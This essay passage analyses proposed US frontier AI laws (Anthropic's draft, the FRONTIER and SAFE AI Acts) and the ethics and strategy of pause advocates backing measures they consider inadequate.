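The right burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If blocking a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 99, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A judge who requires danger to be more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. People who expect AI to bring large medical benefits will rate the harm of blocking much higher than 1, which explains a good deal of the disagreement about licensing.

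### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both have required developers to hire outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have needed no licence and could have certified themselves. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also have competed for customers, but they could have lost their licences for approving a dangerous model.

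To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

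A respectable reason to involve a judge is that a commerce secretary with the power to block models could use it to punish a company for its politics. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure of its motives, but we can judge the draft without knowing them. The original FRONTIER Act also guarded against abuse, with a quick hearing and later review by a court, but it would have kept the model off while the two sides argued, unless a court suspended the final order. Anthropic's draft would have let a developer carry on until the court ruled, unless the judge granted temporary relief.

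The draft also set a ceiling on state regulation. It would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws but left child safety laws alone, much as the FRONTIER Act would on Hashim's reading. It went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a frontier model than it is under existing law. If he is right, the draft would have been worse than the status quo in this respect, even for someone who never expects a pause.

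The most serious problem came from combining this ceiling with a ban on federal standards. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, and states could not have filled the gap. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and forty-one senators could have blocked any change, however outdated the law became. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim found the rigidity especially hard to defend because Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within the next year.

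Timing made the reaction worse. The original FRONTIER Act dates from July, before a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents and public warnings from employees had changed what Congress would consider. The Anthropic draft appeared three months later but was weaker, and Hashim feared it could end a rare opportunity to pass a strong law.

He also praised the draft's provisions on how AI companies should protect their systems and on two dangers that matter a great deal to supporters of a pause: models that escape containment, and AI that carries out AI research. He considered these provisions meaningful improvements on the FRONTIER Act. They don't depend on the ceiling or the court procedure, so a legislator could copy them into a stronger bill.

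After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems. If Congress passed the ceiling first and left the power to set standards to a later bill, that bill would need its own 60 votes, and companies that already had their ceiling would have less reason to support it. A legislator willing to override state laws should insist that the same bill give the regulator the power to set standards, license evaluators and update both sets of rules.

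### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act draft is the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies commit to limits on how quickly their models become more capable, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also make companies keep specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

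Suppose CAISI measured capability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and this length doubled every three months. Over 18 months it would grow 64-fold. If CAISI limited companies to one doubling every six months, task length would grow eightfold over the same period, and testers would have twice as long to examine each new level of ability.

A limit on capabilities is only as good as the test used to enforce it, since a model might get better at designing weapons while its score on software tasks barely changed. Using both a capability limit and a cap on computing would leave fewer gaps, because developers can game a capability test and a computing cap doesn't account for better algorithms. The oversight rule may be the most practical of the three, because inspectors can check whether people are reviewing experiments even if they can't measure what a model can do.

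With this power, CAISI might set the permitted growth rate at or near zero, which could bring supporters of a pause much closer to the strict regime they want without another vote in Congress. Developers would argue in court that a power to limit growth is not a power to stop it, and the major questions doctrine would help them. Supporters of a pause should therefore want the bill to state that the rate may be zero and for how long, while opponents should want it to set a minimum rate. A vague bill may pass more easily, but judges would then decide whether the rate can be zero.

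The draft also holds developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Liability doesn't depend on CAISI having enough staff or on who is president, so it would give developers a reason to be careful even if the agency did nothing.

### Powers that start late

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, those measures would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. An administration that had never supported the law could then decide how to apply it.

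An agency needs time to hire people, consult the public and write standards, and the European Union's experience shows the problems with starting rules before the standards are ready. But the original FRONTIER Act would not have been much faster in this respect. The department would have had up to 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have had up to a year to comply after it licensed a verifier with room for clients. Even if it had licensed one on the 180th day, developers could have waited about 18 months from the bill's passage, and the duty would never have started if the department never licensed one.

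Some duties need much less preparation. In early December 2026, the White House told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. A statute could require incident reports within weeks and make developers follow their own published safety frameworks until the agency's standards are ready. Those frameworks may be weak, but enforcing them for 18 months is better than enforcing nothing. Fixed dates are also safer than dates that depend on an official's first decision, because an administration can't postpone them just by putting off that decision.

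### Triggers and expiry dates

An automatic trigger tightens a law when a stated event happens. For example, a law could let developers use new models internally without permission until two serious containment failures occur in a year, and then require approval. Opponents would have to pass a new law to prevent the change, and 41 senators who support it could block that bill. A sceptic may accept the trigger because the rules tighten only if the danger turns out to be real.

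Congress used a trigger in its 2004 law on private spaceflight. The law limited the safety rules regulators could make for people on board, but let them ban a design or practice that had caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. A trigger like this is much less useful if the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself. It would also give developers a reason to hide incidents that count towards it. A trigger based on what a model can do, as measured by government testers, partly avoids both problems, although the tests would have to be good. The original FRONTIER Act had triggers for extra reports and reviews, but none that tightened a standard automatically.

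Whoever wants to keep an expiring provision has to win the next vote. If a ceiling on state laws expires, companies need 60 senators to renew it, and campaigners can ask for stronger federal rules in return. If the safety duties expire, campaigners need the 60 votes. The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Someone who wants the strict regime should therefore try to put an end date on the ceiling but not on the duties, and should expect the companies to ask for the reverse.

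An end date doesn't guarantee that a ceiling will expire, because Congress often renews temporary measures. The International Center for Law and Economics recommends the spaceflight law's "learning period" as a model for AI. That period was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. The learning period is also a poor model for catastrophic risks, because it limited rules protecting people who had chosen to fly, while regulators continued to license launches to protect people on the ground.

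The dates also have to fit together. If a ceiling lasts three years and the federal duties take 18 months to begin, Congress will have only 18 months of experience with those duties when it decides whether to renew the ceiling. A compulsory review helps if it leads to a decision. The original FRONTIER Act would have given Congress annual reports on safety incidents and on the market for verifiers, but legislators could have ignored these reports. Congress could instead use a fast-track procedure, like the one for trade deals, to guarantee a vote on any stronger standard the agency recommends, so that a simple majority could tighten the law.

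## Decide whether to back a measure one thinks inadequate

A supporter of a pause may think that even a well-drafted measure falls far short of what safety requires. She can still vote for it, campaign for it or say that it is enough, but she needs a different reason for each.

A legislator voting on a bill is choosing between the bill and whatever happens if it fails. If she expects people to be better off with the bill than without it, after allowing for its effect on later votes, she has enough reason to vote yes, even if she thinks it is inadequate.

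Campaigning for a bill takes time and money, so the bill also has to be a better use of them than the alternatives. Suppose a campaign group values an audit law at 5 and a pause at 100. A year of its work could raise the chance of the audit law by four percentage points, an expected gain of 0.2, or the chance of a pause by 0.3 points, an expected gain of 0.3. The group should spend the year on the pause, even if its members would vote for the audit law. But if half a day spent on a statement of support would raise the law's chance by 0.1 points, the statement would be worth 0.005, about eight times the gain from spending that half-day on the pause campaign.

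Michael Dickens reasons similarly in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026). He wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. He would rather put effort into strong rules, but he still welcomes weak ones. He notes that safety groups gave up little by endorsing California's SB 53, because it was not competing with a stronger bill.

Whether a bill is enough is a factual question, so someone who thinks it inadequate can't honestly call it enough, even if saying so would be useful. Even calling it a first step implies that there will be time for a second. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* raises this objection against the head of Anthropic, who recommended starting with transparency laws while expecting "powerful AI" within one or two years.

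### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that we should judge most compromises on their merits but never accept a rotten one, whatever it would gain us. He calls an agreement rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the 1945 Yalta agreement under which Britain sent Soviet prisoners of war back to Stalin, many against their will.

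An audit law that lets companies keep training is not rotten in this sense, even if the training is reckless, whereas a bill that secured audits by authorising the police to use AI to persecute a minority would be. The companies will create a risk of extinction whether or not the audit law passes. So even if exposing everyone to that risk is worse than cruelty and should count too, the law does not establish the risk, and it would help maintain it only if it made a halt less likely. Margalit's absolute ban therefore settles very few votes on AI, and legislators have to weigh the rest.

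### Sharing in a wrong

Even a compromise that isn't rotten can make its supporters complicit in a wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin say that complicity comes in degrees, depending on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it and how much she knows. They also hold that contributing to a wrong can be the best thing to do overall, although the person still has something to answer for.

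Their main example is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Aid workers fed hundreds of thousands of people, but the organisers of the genocide controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left within months, while other sections stayed into 1995 to press for changes. Each had to decide whether helping the refugees justified also supplying the killers.

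For an AI bill, we need to ask which wrong a supporter would be contributing to. A vote for a federal audit law does little to help anyone train a dangerous model, but if the law also bars states from setting stricter rules, the vote helps remove protections that people in California already have. That vote may still be right, but the legislator has to answer for the lost protections and can't claim she voted only for audits. A safety group's endorsement can contribute to a wrong in a way that a vote doesn't, because a developer can quote it to argue that nothing more is needed.

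In 1788, when Parliament limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry, some British abolitionists feared the law would suggest that the slave trade needed better regulation and was not wrong in itself. Parliament still abolished the trade 19 years later, though nobody can tell whether the law delayed abolition.

Catholic teaching on abortion laws addresses the same problem, and one can accept its reasoning without agreeing with the Church about abortion. In a 1995 encyclical, Pope John Paul II considered a legislator who wants to repeal a permissive law but cannot. He held that the legislator may vote for a bill that limits the harm, provided the legislator's complete opposition to abortion is well known. By this reasoning, a legislator who thinks frontier training is wrong may vote for an audit law if a pause cannot pass, the law reduces the danger, and people know she disapproves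 of the training it permits.

### When silence misleads

In their October 2023 forum post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused many people in AI safety of publicly promoting only what they thought feasible while privately wanting all progress towards human-level AI to stop. Leahy and Alfour argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

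They also think it fails as a strategy. When they asked politicians for a halt, they often heard that most safety experts disagreed. Suppose 60 of 100 experts want a halt but only ten say so. A senator who listens to all 100 will conclude that a halt is a fringe idea, and the 50 silent supporters will then see a good reason to stay quiet. Speaking up is hardest for the first few people, and the silence of the rest makes it harder.

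A commenter replied that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is right, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. The commenter also objected that withholding a belief may be misleading, but most people wouldn't call it lying. That is a fair point about the word, but the senator ends up with the same false belief either way.

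Silence misleads listeners when they can reasonably expect to be told more. Nobody expects a press release about audits to list its author's other opinions. But if a senator asks an adviser what would make AI safe, she misleads him by recommending only audits when she thinks they are not enough. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator brought up an earlier statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. After Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he most feared causing "significant harm to the world". That was true but much vaguer than his earlier statement. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that named the risk of extinction.

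Leahy and Alfour have not softened their case for stopping the race, which they restated in *The Compendium*, a long essay they published with three colleagues in 2024.

### What became of Karnofsky's compromise

They criticized, among other things, the enthusiasm for *responsible scaling policies*, in which a company says what safeguards it would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had helped develop the idea. But in 2023 he also said publicly that if it were up to him, the world would pause. His pause would have covered chip production and new algorithms as well as training.

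He was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce. He thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if it were weakly enforced and didn't limit chips, because it would show other countries how serious the danger was. He thought a similar pause would be bad if it rested on an executive order that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement.

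Karnofsky backed scaling policies while saying that he considered them inadequate. They appealed to him because people who disagreed about the size of the risk might still agree on conditions that would justify a pause. He said that regulation should end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

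The compromise has since lost the part that most resembled a pause, Anthropic's implied commitment to stop alone if safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, and the new version, released on February 24, 2026, drops that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason is that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down and they did not.

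Karnofsky gives other reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he never meant the policies to make careful companies stop while others carried on. Staff also felt strong pressure to conclude that a model was below the danger threshold, because admitting it was above could have forced a pause. He expects that pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, though he can imagine circumstances where it would be right. He is still disappointed that so few people want regulation strict enough to keep the risk low.

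Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky's arguments may be right, and his financial interest doesn't refute them. But anyone who backed the original policy for its conditional pause lost their reason for supporting it. People who endorse a compromise should therefore say which provision their support depends on, so that dropping it means losing their endorsement.

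### Why Yudkowsky did not sign

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, wrote that this would be better than no moratorium. He still refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

These two positions are consistent, because signing a letter endorses its account of the problem as well as its request. Someone can therefore want the request to succeed and still be unable to sign. But refusing leaves the letter with fewer names, and so with less weight. Signing and publishing a separate statement asking for more would also have been honest.

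Yudkowsky still wants an international ban. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people who would otherwise die, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. While promoting his 2025 book, he called any result short of a treaty a "sad little consolation prize" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*).

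His argument about the 5% shows that cutting some research may add very little safety, but not that weak laws are useless. If an incident-reporting law raised the chance of an effective ban by one percentage point, it would lower the chance of extinction even if it slowed no research. Dickens supports weak laws partly for this reason. He thinks testing rules and whistleblower protection, for example, could expose behaviour frightening enough to make governments act. He and Yudkowsky want the same ban and disagree mainly about how much weak laws help to bring it about.

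Yudkowsky's conduct suggests he sees some value in improving weaker measures. When the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added limits on chip exports, and he thinks his criticism may have contributed. An adviser can sometimes strengthen a bill by explaining why she won't endorse it yet.

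### Leicht's case against asking for a pause

Leicht, the AI policy writer who has doubts about computing thresholds, argues in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that safety advocates should oppose a pause altogether. He addresses people who care only about preventing catastrophe. In his view, AI is developing under unusually favourable conditions: progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause that broke up this arrangement might let AI development restart somewhere with worse conditions.

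He also doubts that advocates would get the pause they want. A pause could pass only with the votes of people worried about jobs, electricity or the power of big companies, and most of these groups are stronger than the one worried about extinction. Those groups would want a victory before the next election, but a treaty would take years. So Congress would pass a domestic pause and postpone the treaty that would stop training from moving abroad.

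*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply from a pause supporter, says this requires safety advocates to have just enough power to popularise a pause but too little to shape it. It also predicts that the president and national security officials would block a pause that applied only to the United States, or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht answered in the comments that this prediction is very specific, because the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years of talks, yet unable or unwilling to stop it.

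The export limits in the data-centre bill are weak evidence against Leicht. The drafters seem to have listened to a safety advocate on the point that matters most to him, but sponsors can add almost anything to a bill that has no chance of passing. A stronger test would be whether the sponsors kept the limits if wavering senators demanded their removal in return for their votes.

Leicht would start with transparency rules, then build a market for independent audits, then fix whatever problems the audits reveal. The reply raises the question of what happens if the audits show that only a global pause would be safe. Leicht's plan doesn't specifically answer this, and anyone who thinks such a result is likely has good reason to start preparing for a pause now.

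Leicht himself accepts inadequate measures. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that he favoured a federal bill even though it would have stopped states from strengthening their frontier safety laws. He thought the country urgently needed federal expertise and that waiting for a better Congress would take too long.

A related dispute, over whether careful companies should pause alone, began in the autumn of 2026. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the demand that they do so to raise the alarm, arguing that if no global pause follows, they will have given up the lead they could have used for safety research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company moves staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. This version gives up much less of the lead, so campaigners who ask a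 company to stop should say when it may start again.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Campaigners often say that demanding a pause makes an audit law look reasonable. Social scientists call this a positive *radical flank effect*. Leicht doubts that the effect works here, because it needs moderates who share the radicals' aims. When Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez proposed the data-centre ban, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the idea instead of offering a milder version.

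Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or action on climate change. Its description stayed the same, but a second group in the same movement had either moderate or radical aims and tactics. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderate group look less extreme and increased support for it. Radical aims did not have this effect. A pause is a radical aim, and most people who want one campaign for it peacefully, so the study gives little support to the claim that asking for a pause helps an audit bill.

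In a British study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the activist group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the protests took place during a United Nations climate summit, which may explain part of the rise.

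Radical tactics can also hurt a cause. Omar Wasow studied American civil rights protests from 1960 to 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. He estimates that violent protests moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. People who want a pause therefore have a practical reason to reject violence as well as a moral one.

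An older experiment is closer to the position of a lobbyist who asks for a pause and settles for audits. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and only 17% agreed. Among students who had first refused a request to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for two years, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. Each group had only 24 students, but a larger replication published in 2021 found the effect again. The effect tends to appear only when the same person makes both requests, one soon after the other, so it is weak evidence about whether one group's demands help another's. Senators are also experienced negotiators and may be harder to persuade than students.

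The research gives campaigners no good reason to exaggerate or hide what they want. In Simpson's experiments, radical aims did not reduce support for the moderate group, and in Cialdini's experiments, refusing one request made people more likely to agree to the next.

### A statement that misleads nobody

A supporter of a pause can endorse a measure and criticize it in the same sentence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's latest proposals "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He then writes that he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

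Some measures are too small to praise, because praise would make people think they matter much more than they do. For example, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it to help improve future models. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

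The revised FRONTIER Act of December 2026 does more than that. A group that wants a pause could say:

> We ask Congress to pass the revised FRONTIER Act, although it would not make frontier AI safe. It would bring in independent verifiers, let the government block a dangerous model and leave stronger state laws in force. But it sets no binding federal safety standards, and companies could keep training more powerful models. We want an international pause on that training, with inspections, until developers can show that they can control what they build. We will keep campaigning for a pause even if this Act passes. If Congress adds a clause that overrides state safety laws without setting strong federal standards to replace them, we will oppose the bill.

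The opening sentence contains both the support and the criticism, because a journalist may quote only one sentence. The statement includes the group's real aim, so a senator who votes for the Act can't later complain that the group hid it. In the last sentence, the group tells negotiators which change would make it withdraw its endorsement.

If the group admits the Act's limits, the Act should lose few supporters. In the experiments on green energy and carbon taxes, support for the mild measure hardly changed when people learned how little it would do. The admission gives opponents a line to quote, but the group's views on a pause are already on its website.

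A coalition whose members disagree about a pause can't use this wording. Its members could explain in a joint statement why they all support the Act and say that they disagree about what should follow. Each member could then publish its own aim. Someone who supports the Act but thinks a pause would be a mistake should say that too.

The group has to say the same thing in private as it does in public. If a senator asks whether the Act would be enough, the group's lobbyist should say no, and then explain why the senator should vote for it anyway.
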